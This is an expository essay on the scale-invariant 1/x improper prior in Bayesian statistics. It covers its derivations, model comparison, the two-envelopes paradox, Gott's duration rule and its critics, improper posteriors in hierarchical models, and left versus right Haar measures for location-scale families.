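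Suppose the quantity at each level equals the one above it multiplied by an independent random factor. The logarithm of the bottom quantity is then the starting logarithm plus a sum of independent steps. If the steps average zero and have finite variance v, then after N levels the sum is approximately normal with variance Nv. As N grows, this distribution becomes wider and flatter, so the ratio of the probabilities of any two fixed intervals of equal length on the log scale approaches 1. The limit is the 1/x prior. It doesn't depend on the starting value or, under mild conditions, on the distribution of the steps. An advantage over truncation is that no one has to choose bounds.

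The result depends on the steps averaging zero. For normal steps with mean m and variance v, Roberts and Rosenthal found that the limiting density of the logarithm z is proportional to e^(mz/v). The corresponding density of x is proportional to x^(m/v − 1), so every relatively invariant prior can arise this way, and the flat prior arises when m equals v.

It is easy to choose a hierarchy that drifts. The paper opens with one in which each level has an exponential distribution whose mean is the level above. The logarithm of a standard exponential variable averages about −0.58, so this hierarchy drifts downward, and applying the paper's general result for steps with drift gives a limit proportional to x^(−1.46). If the level above is the rate instead of the mean, the drift reverses at every step and cancels, and the limit is 1/x. Both hierarchies look like reasonable ways to hedge. To choose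 one without drift, we have to treat upward and downward changes of scale alike, which is close to what we wanted to derive.

### A base measure for maximum entropy

Jaynes thought there was a more constructive way to look at the infinite total than as the result of an idealisation. On this view the 1/x prior is the starting point from which we calculate a prior, and need not describe anyone's beliefs. The calculation uses the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution consistent with what we know. For a continuous quantity, Jaynes defined the entropy of a density p as

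H = −∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx,

where m is a base measure. A change of variables multiplies p and m by the same Jacobian factor, so H stays the same. Without m, the most spread-out distribution would depend on whether we described a cube by its side or its volume.

If we know the averages of some functions f₁, f₂ and so on, the solution is

p(x) = m(x) exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …)/Z,

where Z makes the total 1 and the constants λ fit the known averages. Jaynes obtained m from the invariance argument, which for a scale parameter gives 1/x. If we know only that x lies between two bounds, the solution is the log-uniform distribution. Multiplying m by a constant only adds a constant to H, so the arbitrary factor has no effect. The infinite total does no harm in itself, because m is not a probability distribution.

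Suppose that a length lies between 1 and 1,000 mm. The log-uniform distribution on that range has a mean of 999/ln 1,000, or about 145 mm. If we then learn that the mean is 145 mm, λ is zero and the distribution does not change. If we learn instead that the mean is 300 mm, λ is positive and the density becomes proportional to e^(λx)/x, which shifts probability towards longer lengths.

The method fails if we know only the mean and have no bounds on x, because the solution would be proportional to e^(−λx)/x, which still has infinite mass near zero. If we also know the average of ln x, the solution is a gamma distribution. A flat base measure would give the same distribution, because the constraint on ln x contributes a power of x that absorbs the factor 1/x.

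Jaynes called the invariant distribution a "pre-prior" and accepted that it does not strictly represent any realistic state of knowledge. This view avoids the paradoxes of infinite mass, but it gives up the original aim of using the 1/x prior to express total ignorance as a state of belief. A person who knows nothing about a quantity still has no probability distribution for it.

### Comparing models

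The arbitrary constant in an improper prior cancels when we compare values of one quantity, but it need not cancel when we compare models. The standard tool for comparing models is the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under the other, with each model's unknown parameters averaged over their priors. Kass and Wasserman describe it as the ratio of the posterior odds to the prior odds.

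Suppose we count events from a radioactive source for one minute. Model A states that the rate is exactly 1 per minute, and model B leaves the rate λ unknown, with prior c/λ. If we see n events, the probability under A is e^(−1)/n!. Under B it is

∫ (e^(−λ) λⁿ/n!) (c/λ) dλ = c (n − 1)!/n!.

The Bayes factor in favour of A is therefore e^(−1)/(c (n − 1)!). With three events the factor is 0.18/c, which favours B by more than 5 to 1 if c = 1 and favours A by 18 to 1 if c = 0.01. The 1/x prior does not determine c, so the Bayes factor has no definite value.

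A log-uniform prior c/x over a range of D decades has a definite constant, c = 1/(D ln 10), but the result depends on D.

| Decades covered by the prior | Bayes factor for A, 3 events | Bayes factor for A, 10 events |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1 to 107,000 |
| 100 | 42 | 1 to 4,300 |
| 1,000 | 424 | 1 to 430 |

These figures assume that the range comfortably covers the rates that fit the data. Widening it further would hardly change the posterior for λ within model B, but it would steadily shift the comparison towards model A, because B would spread its probability over more rates that fit the data poorly. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Ten events in a minute are such strong evidence against a rate of 1 that B would be favoured for any sensible range, but with three events the favoured model depends on the choice of bounds.

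The LessWrong post makes a related complaint that a good prior gives high probability to the truth, whereas an improper prior would make every outcome infinitely surprising. In the table, widening the range from 100 to 1,000 decades divides the density at every value in the original range by ten. One commenter replied that surprise makes no sense for an improper distribution. That is true, but a Bayes factor penalises the lower density, so the complaint does apply when we compare models.

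Jeffreys avoided the problem by using different priors for testing and for estimation. According to Kass and Wasserman, he generally kept his estimation priors for parameters that both models share, such as an unknown standard deviation. The constant then cancels, provided the parameter means the same thing in both models. He used proper priors for the parameter under test: a uniform density for an unknown chance of success, and a Cauchy distribution for the mean of normal data. Kass and Wasserman argue that impropriety is not the main practical difficulty, because very diffuse proper priors tend to cause similar trouble. Every prior in the table is proper, which illustrates their point.

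### The two envelopes

A well-known puzzle turns the infinite mass of the 1/x prior into bad advice. Two envelopes contain money, one twice as much as the other. You pick one at random and are about to open it when someone offers you the other. If yours contains a, the other contains either 2a or a/2. If these are equally likely, the other is worth on average

(1/2)(2a) + (1/2)(a/2) = 1.25a.

This reasoning implies that you should switch whatever a is, and then switch back. But switching cannot help, because you chose at random.

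The doubtful step is the claim that your envelope is equally likely to hold the smaller or the larger sum whatever amount you find. Let g be the prior density of the smaller sum. You can see a because the smaller sum is a, which has density g(a), or because it is a/2. The density of twice the smaller sum at a is (1/2)g(a/2), where the 1/2 is a Jacobian factor. Each case also carries a factor of 1/2 for the random choice, which cancels. The probability that you hold the smaller sum is therefore

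g(a) / (g(a) + (1/2) g(a/2)).

For g(x) = 1/x, both terms in the denominator are 1/a, so the probability is 1/2 for every a. The 1/x prior therefore justifies the step that leads to 1.25a. As Gill explains, a Bayesian who knows nothing about the smaller sum also knows nothing about twice that sum, so the amount in her envelope doesn't help her tell whether she holds the smaller or the larger sum.

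Ronald Christensen and Jessica Utts published a Bayesian analysis of the puzzle in 1992 that traced the paradox to an improper prior. Their formula left out the Jacobian factor, an omission they corrected in 1996 in an exchange of letters with Nelson Blachman. Without the factor, a flat density appears to give a probability of 1/2 for every amount. Under the correct formula, a flat density gives 2/3, which makes the other envelope worth 1.5a, and the 1/x prior gives 1/2.

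Gill proves that no proper prior can make the probability that you hold the larger sum 1/2 for every amount you might see. Let A be the amount in your envelope and B the amount in the other, and suppose that both have finite averages. When A is larger than B, the average of A is greater than the average of B. Because you chose at random, the average of B when A is larger equals the average of A when B is larger. So A is larger on average when you hold the larger sum, and the probability that you hold it must depend on the amount you see. If the averages are infinite, the same argument works for the arctangents of the amounts, which are bounded and keep the same order.

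A finite example shows what happens to the apparent gain. Let the smaller sum be 1, 2, 4, …, 512 dollars, with probability 1/10 each. Choosing an envelope at random then gives 20 equally likely cases.

| Amount you see | Number of cases | Total gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2, 4, …, 512 | 18 | +511 |
| 1,024 | 1 | −512 |
| All amounts | 20 | 0 |

For each of the nine amounts from 2 to 512, the other envelope is equally likely to hold double or half, so switching gains 25% on average. In the single case where you see 1,024, switching loses exactly as much as the net gain from switching in the other 19 cases combined.

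Adding more doublings makes this loss rarer but larger. With n possible values for the smaller sum, you see the top amount with probability 1/(2n), and you lose 2ⁿ⁻¹ if you switch. The expected loss from this case is about one sixth of the average amount in an envelope, however large n is. In the limit there is no top amount, so this loss disappears and switching has an expected gain at every amount. The convergence that Bioche and Druilhet defined does not prevent this, because it covers only functions that vanish outside a compact set, and the gain from switching is not such a function.

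So the 1/x prior gives reasonable advice to a player who has seen an amount well inside the range of possible sums. It is a mistake to infer "I should switch without looking" from "I would switch whatever I saw", because that inference averages over all amounts, including those at the top of the range. Under Rényi's reading, the prior has infinite total mass, so this average does not exist and the paradox does not arise.

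The paradox can also arise with a proper prior. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the smaller sum the value 2ⁿ with probability (1/4)(3/4)ⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1. If you see any amount a above 1, you hold the smaller sum with probability 3/7, and the other envelope is worth (3/7)(2a) + (4/7)(a/2) = 8a/7 on average. If you see 1, the other envelope holds 2. Switching again looks profitable at every amount. The average sum in an envelope is infinite, so the expected gain from switching without looking is infinity minus infinity.

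## What the 1/x prior implies once a value has been observed

The two-envelopes paradox comes from averaging over every amount that might turn up. Reasoning from one observed value is sounder, because a single positive observation from a scale family always turns the 1/x prior into a proper posterior.

### One observation from a scale family

Let x be an observation with density

(1/θ) g(x/θ),

where g is a fixed density on the positive numbers and θ is the unknown scale. This is the same as writing x = θu, where u has density g. If x is the lifetime of a light bulb and θ is the mean lifetime, then u is the bulb's lifetime as a multiple of the mean.

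To find the weight that the 1/x prior gives to x before we see it, we multiply by the prior 1/θ and integrate over θ. Substituting u = x/θ gives

∫ (1/θ) g(x/θ) dθ/θ = (1/x) ∫ g(u) du = 1/x.

The observation therefore has the same weighting as the scale. In logarithms, ln x = ln θ + ln u, and adding an independent random amount to a quantity with a uniform weighting leaves the weighting uniform. The total over all x is infinite, but the weight at any particular x is finite, so we can divide by it. The posterior density of θ is

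x g(x/θ)/θ²,

which integrates to 1 for every positive x and every g.

No other power of θ has this property. With the prior θ^(a−1), the weight of x is x^(a−1) times the average of u^(−a), and for every a except 0 there is some g that makes this average infinite. This gives a reason to prefer a = 0 without assuming that a range and its stretched copy are equally likely. The reason is fairly practical, though, since most people work with one g at a time.

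Before the observation, u = x/θ has density g whatever θ is, and under the posterior it has density g whatever x is. Posterior intervals therefore coincide with confidence intervals, which are built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. For example, suppose that we wait 10 minutes for an event and that waiting times have an exponential distribution with mean θ. Then u lies between 0.0253 and 3.69 with probability 95%, so the 95% interval for θ runs from 10/3.69 to 10/0.0253, or from 2.7 to 395 minutes. A Bayesian with the 1/x prior and a statistician who uses no prior get the same interval, but only the Bayesian will say that θ lies in it with probability 95% given this particular wait.

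Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, reviews how far this agreement extends. In large samples with one unknown parameter, one-sided posterior bounds match confidence bounds to first order only under Jeffreys's general rule. This rule sets the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much an observation tells us on average about the parameter. For a scale family the Fisher information is a constant divided by θ², so the rule gives 1/θ. Ghosh also discusses a different criterion, which chooses the prior to maximise a chi-square distance between prior and posterior. For the exponential distribution, it gives θ^(−3/2).

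### Predicting the next value

Suppose the first exponential waiting time was x₁. The next one exceeds y with probability e^(−y/θ) if we know θ. Averaging over the posterior x₁e^(−x₁/θ)/θ² gives

P(next value exceeds y) = x₁/(x₁ + y).

The next value exceeds the first with probability 1/2. It exceeds nine times the first with probability 1/10, and is less than a ninth of the first with the same probability. The predictive distribution has an infinite mean because large values of θ remain possible after one observation.

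With the prior θ^(a−1), the same calculation gives (x₁/(x₁ + y))^(1−a) as the probability that the next value exceeds y. For a = 1/2, the next value exceeds the first with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71. For the prior θ^(−3/2), which has a = −1/2, the probability is about 0.35. A flat prior on θ has a = 1 and gives no posterior after a single observation. All these priors are relatively invariant, but only the 1/x prior makes the next value equally likely to be larger or smaller than the first.

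Fiorillo and Kim (2021), in *The Objective Bayesian Probability that an Unknown Positive Real Variable Is Greater*, prove that, far beyond the exponential case, an unknown positive number x₂ is larger than a known one x₁ with probability 1/2. Many people find this surprising because the range above x₁ is infinite while the range below it is finite. The proofs require the two numbers to be related but exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the joint weighting unchanged. They also require that nothing is known about scale and that the distribution of x₂ given x₁ has a finite total. If the numbers were unrelated, x₂ would keep its 1/x weighting after we saw x₁ and would have no median.

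The shortest of their proofs uses logarithms. Without information about scale, the joint density of ln x₁ and ln x₂ does not change when we shift both by the same amount, so it depends only on their difference. Exchangeability makes the density the same for a difference of d as for −d. The distribution of ln x₂ given ln x₁ is therefore symmetric about ln x₁, so x₁ is the median of x₂ given x₁.

The posterior for the scale gives the same result. Write x₁ = θu₁ and x₂ = θu₂, where u₁ and u₂ are independent draws from g. Since u₁ still has density g after we learn x₁, the probability that x₂ is larger than x₁ is the probability that u₂ is larger than u₁, which is 1/2.

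Under any proper prior, the second of two exchangeable draws is still larger than the first with probability 1/2, averaged over all pairs. But the probability cannot be 1/2 for every value of x₁, by the argument that Gill used for the two envelopes. For example, if θ has a log-uniform distribution between 1 mm and 1 km, someone who sees x₁ = 3 km should expect the next value to be smaller. So the result depends on complete ignorance of scale, and Fiorillo and Kim take the uniform weighting of logarithms as an axiom. The result follows from the 1/x prior, but someone who rejects that prior has no reason to accept it.

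More data also remove the symmetry. If the exponential model has produced m values, all equal to 1, the median of the next is m(2^(1/m) − 1). This is 1 for m = 1 and 0.83 for m = 2, because two identical values make very large scales much less probable than one does. As m grows, the median falls towards ln 2, about 0.69, the median of an exponential distribution with mean 1.

Fiorillo and Kim also accept that we usually know something about the scale, for example that stars are far away and particles are light by human standards. They suggest that a person who knows only the standard units should take one metre as the median of an unknown distance, because people chose those units to be close to human size. If that is right, anyone who knows what a metre is already has one observation, so the 1/x prior no longer applies.

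### How long will it last?

The best-known use of these results concerns things that are still going on. Suppose something will last a total time T, and we come across it at age t. If our arrival is equally likely to fall at any moment of its life, t has a uniform distribution between 0 and T. This is a scale family in which u = t/T is uniform between 0 and 1, so the 1/x prior on T gives the posterior density

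t/T², for T greater than t.

The probability that the total lifetime T exceeds k times the present age t is 1/k. The median of T is therefore 2t, so there is a 50% chance that the thing will last at least as long again, and a 10% chance that it will last beyond ten times its present age.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same numbers without a prior. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old (Caves 2000, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*). He reasoned that, since nothing was special about the time of his visit, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case the Wall would last between a third and three times as long again as it already had, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. In 1993 Gott published a 95% version, in which the future lies between 1/39 of the past and 39 times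 the past. He took the human species to be 200,000 years old and concluded that it would probably last at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million.

Gott's argument gives a confidence interval. Whatever T is, a visitor who arrives at a random moment has a 95% chance of arriving in the middle 95% of the life. To conclude that this Wall, at eight years old, has a 95% chance of ending within the stated limits, we need a prior for T. P. Buch made this point in a letter to *Nature*, and Gott replied by adopting the 1/x prior. Among the powers of T, no other choice reproduces his numbers:

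| Prior density for T | Chance that T exceeds 2t | Median of T | Chance that T exceeds 10t |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(−1/2) | 0.71 | 4t | 0.32 |
| 1/T | 0.50 | 2t | 0.10 |
| T^(−3/2) | 0.35 | 1.6t | 0.03 |
| 1/T² | 0.25 | 1.4t | 0.01 |

The argument also works for counts. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes a version that Gott published in 1994, in which an observer learns that he is number r in a sequence of unknown length N. Given N, each rank has probability 1/N, so a prior of k/N gives a posterior proportional to 1/N² for N ≥ r. According to the paper, the usual defence of this improper prior is that the posterior has a finite sum. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives the example of picking a random house on a street. If its number is n, the posterior median for the number of houses is about 2n.

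### Caves and Olum against Gott's rule

To find where Gott's rule goes wrong, Caves began with cases in which we already know the answer. The rule gives a woman on her 50th birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. A prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and sees that it has run for 20. The rule gives a probability of 2/3 that at least 10 minutes remain, although the prisoner knows that exactly 10 minutes remain.

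In both cases we know a relevant time scale, so a careful user would not apply the 1/x prior. These examples count against Gott's claim to have a universal rule, but not against the prior. Caves also objects to the derivation itself, and that objection applies even when we know nothing about the scale.

Suppose that half of all plays run for 10 days and half for 100 days, and that plays open at a steady rate. At a random moment, ten times as many long plays as short ones will be running. If we then learn that one of these plays is 5 days old, its age favours the short run by a factor of ten, since a 10-day play spends a tenth of its run at any given day and a 100-day play only a hundredth. The two factors cancel, so the play is equally likely to be of either kind. We would reach the same answer without considering random moments, because half the plays that reach their fifth day go on to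 run for 100.

Gott's Bayesian derivation includes the second factor but omits the first. With both, learning the age t rules out durations shorter than t and leaves the rest of the prior unchanged. In a sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves called the derivation from the 1/x prior "dead wrong". Gott's rule requires a prior of 1/T² for durations. With the 1/x prior, the density above t is still proportional to 1/T and its integral is infinite, so there is no posterior.

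The objection is correct if the prior describes the durations of all things of that kind. It is weaker if the prior describes something we already know to be in progress. Caves notes that when the durations of all such things have the density 1/T², the durations of those found in progress have the density T · 1/T² = 1/T. The 1/T prior then already accounts for the greater chance of finding long durations in progress, and Gott's calculation holds. Caves also derives 1/T² from a scale argument, by requiring that the joint density of past and future keep its form when we stretch both by the same factor. So two people who both claim ignorance of scale can choose priors that differ by a factor of T, if one means all durations and the other means only those found in progress. Jaynes's argument does not settle which prior to use, because it begins after someone has decided what the unknown quantity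 is.

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, makes the same correction and also objects to the prior itself. Gott had suggested cutting off the 1/x prior at 10^5,000,000 years. The prior then spreads its probability evenly over about 5,000,000 factors of ten, so it gives the Wall only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting between 1 and 100,000 years. Anyone who would have thought this more likely when the Wall was built does not hold this prior.

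The cut-off hardly affects the posterior once the Wall has reached a known age, but the rule also gives strange answers at early ages. If someone had applied it when the Wall was one day old, it would have given the Wall about a 1 in 2,900 chance of lasting eight years. At that point the builders' plans would have been a much better guide than the Wall's age.

### Why the rule often seems to work

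Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day his 1993 paper appeared. According to Ord, 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within their 95% limits. Of 313 world leaders in power that day, 94% left office within their 95% limits.

Olum looked at the running times of Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. The 1/x prior would put equal numbers of shows in all intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio. The numbers instead peak at runs of 50 to 100 days, after which the density falls roughly as T^(−1.7). This is close to the 1/T² that Caves says the rule needs, so the rule does fairly well for long-running shows. It does badly for short runs, giving a show that has run for four days a 97.5% probability of closing within another 156 days, when the figure in Olum's data was 78%. On this account, the rule's successes come from two errors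 that partly cancel, because the prior puts too much weight on long runs and the missing factor reduces that weight.

The tests are weak evidence in any case, because if we visit plays at random moments, we will be in the middle 95% of their runs about 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of running times. Ord illustrates this by estimating, on every birthday of every person, that the years left equal the years lived. Half of these estimates will be too low and half too high, but they will be far too high for most 80-year-olds and far too low for most children. Using the actual median remaining lifetime at each age would be much more accurate. So a rule can be well calibrated over a mixed sample and still give the wrong probability for something whose age we know.

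Caves made the same point with dogs. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department, six of them over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not reach twice its age, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. Under the rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so Gott's expected gain was $3,000. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a random dog from the sample. When Caves checked in 2008, all six dogs had died, and he would have won every bet.

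Ord is more sympathetic to the rule and treats it as a case of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have already lasted longer to have more time left. In the broad form of the effect, the expected remaining life increases with age. In the narrow form, it always equals the age, which requires the probability of lasting beyond T to fall as 1/T². If instead the median remaining life always equals the age, that probability falls as 1/T, which is Gott's rule.

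Several processes can produce this pattern. Suppose that an object has a constant hazard rate k, meaning a constant chance of ending per unit of time, like a radioactive atom. If we know k, its age tells us nothing about its future. If we don't know k and spread our probability evenly from 0 to K, the chance of survival to time T is

(1 − e^(−KT))/(KT),

which is close to 1/(KT) for large T. The median remaining life then approaches the age. The object is not getting any sturdier, but each year it survives is evidence that its hazard was low all along. A hazard that grows as a power of time still gives a form of the effect, whereas one that grows exponentially, as human mortality does in later life, removes it. Another mechanism, which Ord takes from Nassim Taleb, is an object whose health drifts at random until it hits a fatal lower limit. It gives a median remaining life of three times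 the age, the same as the first row of the table.

Observing the Lindy effect does not support the 1/x prior in particular. Ord calls Gott's derivation remarkable because it gets the effect from ignorance alone, but notes that it depends heavily on knowing exactly nothing. Any information about what kind of thing is being observed, or how long similar things have lasted, will usually change the result.

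### When there is no posterior

The 1/x prior has infinite mass both near zero and at large values, and the data must remove both infinities. If the likelihood approaches a positive number as the unknown quantity goes to zero or to infinity, the total remains infinite and Bayes's theorem gives no distribution. Caves's version of the duration problem is an example, since a phenomenon that has not yet ended is compatible with arbitrarily long durations.

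Rounding can cause the same failure at zero. Suppose we want to know the typical size x of an instrument's errors. We use it to measure a standard length once, to the nearest millimetre, and the reading is exactly right. An instrument with no error would certainly give this reading, so the likelihood approaches 1 as x goes to zero, and the 1/x prior yields no proper posterior. One unrounded error would be enough to give a proper posterior, because the unrounded errors form a scale family, but we cannot tell from the rounded reading how small the error was.

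#### A rate after zero events

Jaynes derived the 1/x prior for the rate λ of a random process. If we then watch for a time t and count n events, the posterior is proportional to

λ^(n−1) e^(−λt).

This has a finite total when n is at least 1. When n = 0, the likelihood e^(−λt) approaches 1 as λ goes to zero, and the total is infinite. A source that emits nothing in a minute may emit one particle a day or one in the age of the universe, and the 1/x prior gives each factor of ten in λ the same mass.

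A log-uniform prior avoids the infinity, but the answer then depends on its lower bound. Suppose we see no events in one minute. If the prior goes down to 10⁻¹⁰ per minute, the probability that the rate exceeds one per 100 minutes is 18%. If it goes down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the probability is 1.8%. Nobody has a good reason to choose one bound over the other.

The usual substitute is λ^(−1/2), which Ghosh lists as Jeffreys's prior for a count of random events. After no events in time t, it gives a proper posterior with mean 1/(2t) and a 95% upper bound of 1.92/t, compared with 3.00/t under a flat prior. However, λ^(−1/2) is not neutral between orders of magnitude, because it gives each factor of ten about 3.2 times the mass of the one below.

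Jeffreys's rule gives λ^(−1/2) here but 1/λ for a waiting time because the two experiments are designed differently. If we wait until the first event, the waiting time can be any positive number and has scale 1/λ, so we again have a scale family. We also always observe one event, so the problem of zero events cannot arise. If we fix the time and count events, the result is a whole number, and we cannot rescale a count of 2 to 2.5. Yet when one event happens in a time t, both experiments give the same likelihood up to a constant, λe^(−λt). The posterior mean is 1/t with the prior 1/λ and 1.5/t with λ^(−1/2). So under Jeffreys's rule, two people with the same ignorance about λ and the same evidence can reach different conclusions because they planned to stop at different points.

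If the prior on λ is flat instead, then after a time t without an event, the chance of a further time s without one is t/(t + s), which is Gott's rule. The flat prior on λ gives the duration T until the first event the density 1/T², the one that Caves identified.

#### The spread between groups

The failure is more serious in hierarchical models, which statisticians use to analyse many related groups together, such as the effect of a treatment in several hospitals. The groups' true effects vary around an average with standard deviation τ. If we observe each effect with an error of standard deviation 1, an observed effect has variance 1 + τ², which is still positive when τ = 0. The likelihood is therefore positive at τ = 0, and the prior 1/τ gives no proper posterior, however many groups we have.

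This happens even when the groups clearly differ. Suppose that the average effect is known to be 0 and four groups have observed effects of 3, −3, 1 and −1. The likelihood of τ is proportional to

(1 + τ²)^(−2) e^(−10/(1 + τ²)).

The likelihood peaks at τ = 2, where it is about 120 times as high as at zero. But it is nearly constant below τ = 0.1, so each factor of ten by which we extend the prior downward adds about the same mass to the unnormalized posterior. If a log-uniform prior extends ten factors of ten below 0.1, the posterior probability that τ is less than 0.1 is about 14%. With 63 factors of ten it is about one half, and it approaches 1 as we lower the bound further. We could therefore make the posterior favour practically identical groups by choosing a sufficiently vague prior.

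The same prior causes no trouble for the standard deviation of the measurements themselves. A nonzero deviation from a known mean is impossible if that standard deviation is zero, so the likelihood vanishes there. But we observe the spread between groups, τ, only through other errors of known size. Those errors set a scale, so rescaling τ while they stay fixed is not a symmetry of the problem.

A flat density for τ has finite mass near zero, and it gives a proper posterior in this example because large values of τ make the data very unlikely. With only one group, the posterior would have infinite mass at large values of τ. Most applied researchers now use proper priors that have a finite density at zero and decline for large values, and they often cite a 2006 paper by the statistician Andrew Gelman. The half-normal prior, which is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero,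 has this shape. The half-t and half-Cauchy priors do too, but their tails are heavier, so they allow occasional very large values.

Recent papers choose among these according to how well the data determine τ. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) has at least 100 sites, enough to determine τ well, and uses half-normal priors because their lighter tails make the computation more stable. *Using Bayesian Sequential Logistic Regression to Model the Organ Transplant Selection Process* (2026) uses half-t priors with three degrees of freedom and refits the model with a half-Cauchy prior to see whether the results change. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026) uses weakly informative priors, which exclude extreme values but otherwise let the data determine the estimates,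 partly because they give proper posteriors. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) advises researchers to replace diffuse priors on variances with weakly informative ones and to check routinely how much their conclusions depend on the prior.

All of them require choosing a number, which the 1/x prior was meant to avoid. For a half-normal prior, that number is the scale φ. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) calculates that, before any data, an individual effect that varies around zero has a median size of 0.37φ, and its size lies between 0.01φ and 2.18φ with probability 90%. The choice of φ matters because clinical trials usually have too few subgroups to estimate τ precisely. One option the paper suggests is setting φ to the treatment effect that the trial's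 planners assumed. If they change the effect's unit, φ changes with it, and the prior still describes the same beliefs.

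## An unknown scale together with an unknown location

People who do not know the scale σ of their measurements usually do not know the mean μ either. Most statisticians take the natural step of multiplying a constant density for μ, as for any location parameter, by 1/σ. But if we extend the argument for the 1/x prior and require the joint measure to be exactly invariant under every change of unit and origin, we get 1/σ² instead.

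### Two ways to combine transformations

A change of unit and origin replaces each reading x by ax + b, where a is greater than 0. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit uses a = 1.8 and b = 32. These transformations form a group, so applying two in succession gives another of the same kind, but the order matters. Doubling 1 and then adding 3 gives 5, while adding 3 first and then doubling gives 8.

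The parameters also describe such a transformation. We can write a measurement as x = μ + σu, where u is an error with a fixed distribution, so the pair (μ, σ) stands for "multiply by σ, then add μ". We can therefore apply another such transformation either before or after it.

Suppose we change the unit and origin of the finished measurement. Then

ax + b = (aμ + b) + aσu,

and the pair (μ, σ) becomes (aμ + b, aσ). A small rectangle of parameter values grows by a factor of a in both directions, so the Jacobian factor is a². An invariant density must satisfy f(μ, σ) = a² f(aμ + b, aσ). Putting μ = 0 and σ = 1 gives f(b, a) = f(0, 1)/a², which is the density 1/σ². Mathematicians write the later transformation on the left, so they call this the left Haar measure.

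Now apply the extra transformation to u, before σ and μ act on it:

μ + σ(au + b) = (μ + bσ) + aσu.

Multiplying on the right by (b, a) turns the pair (μ, σ) into (μ + bσ, aσ). The shift in μ preserves area and the rescaling multiplies σ by a, so the Jacobian factor is a. Invariance then requires f(μ, σ) = a f(μ + bσ, aσ), and the solution is 1/σ, the right Haar measure. If μ is known to be zero, only the rescalings remain. Multiplying σ by a gives the same result in either order, so the theorem for a single positive quantity had one answer.

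The density 1/σ is thus not invariant under a change of unit. For μ between 0 and 1 cm and σ between 1 and 2 cm, the mass under 1/σ² is 1/2 whether we work in centimetres or millimetres. Under 1/σ, the mass is 0.69 in centimetres and 6.9 in millimetres. This factor of 10 is the same for every range, so it cancels in Bayes's theorem. Every density σ^(−r) changes only by a constant factor under multiplication from either side, so, as with a single scale, invariance up to a constant does not determine the exponent.

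### Jeffreys's general rule and his exception to it

The square root of the Fisher information, the rule that gave 1/θ for a scale family, does not need a group. Jeffreys (1946) proposed it as his general rule in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*. For one parameter θ, the information is the average of −d²ℓ/dθ² over the possible observations, where ℓ is the logarithm of the density of the data. If η is another parameter for the same model, the information for θ equals the information for η times (dη/dθ)². Taking the square root gives the Jacobian factor |dη/dθ|, as Wolpert shows in the lecture notes *Statistical Inference*, so the rule gives the same measure whichever parameter it is applied to.

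With several parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix, and the prior is the square root of its determinant. For one normal observation,

ℓ = −ln σ − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant.

For a single normal observation, the Fisher information is 1/σ² for μ and 2/σ² for σ, and the cross term is zero. The determinant is therefore 2/σ⁴, and Jeffreys' rule, which takes its square root, gives a prior proportional to 1/σ². This prior matches the left Haar measure, and Kass and Wasserman note that the two generally agree in models built on a group.

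Jeffreys rejected this result. To see why, let n observations have mean x̄, and let S be the sum of their squared deviations from x̄. If we multiply the likelihood by σ^(−r) and integrate over σ, the posterior density of μ is proportional to

[S + n(μ − x̄)²]^(−(n + r − 1)/2).

This is a Student t distribution with n + r − 2 degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails and so more uncertainty about μ. The density 1/σ gives n − 1, the number used in standard non-Bayesian methods, which deduct one for estimating the mean from the same data. The density 1/σ² gives n.

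The discrepancy is one degree of freedom for a single mean, and it grows with the number of means. For k groups with separate means and a common σ, the general rule gives the prior σ^(−(k+1)). Each extra mean adds a factor of 1/σ, which cancels the lost degree of freedom. With 30 observations, the posterior for a mean has 30 degrees of freedom whether we estimate one mean or ten. The prior 1/σ gives 29 degrees of freedom with one mean and 20 with ten.

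The general rule does worse in an example that Kass and Wasserman take from Neyman and Scott. The data are pairs of observations, each pair with its own unknown mean and all with the same σ. As the number of pairs grows, the posterior mean of σ² converges to half the true value under the general rule, and to the true value under 1/σ. More data do not correct the general rule's error because each new pair adds an unknown mean, which puts another factor of 1/σ in the prior.

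Jeffreys's remedy was to judge μ and σ independent in advance and apply the rule to each separately. The rule gives a constant for μ when σ is fixed and 1/σ for σ when μ is fixed, so the joint prior is their product, 1/σ. Independence alone cannot justify this prior, because 1/σ² is also a product of a constant and a function of σ. The result depends on applying the rule separately, which Jeffreys did because applying it jointly gave results he found unacceptable.

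### Whether Jaynes chose the natural group

Jaynes obtained 1/σ from invariance by a different route. He considered the transformation

μ′ = μ + b, σ′ = aσ, x′ − μ′ = a(x − μ).

The change of variables from (μ, σ) to (μ + b, aσ) has Jacobian factor a. The sampling distribution has the same form in the new variables, so Jaynes's desideratum requires the two priors to be the same function, as it did for the observers with different watches. This gives f(μ, σ) = a f(μ + b, aσ), whose solution is f(μ, σ) = constant/σ.

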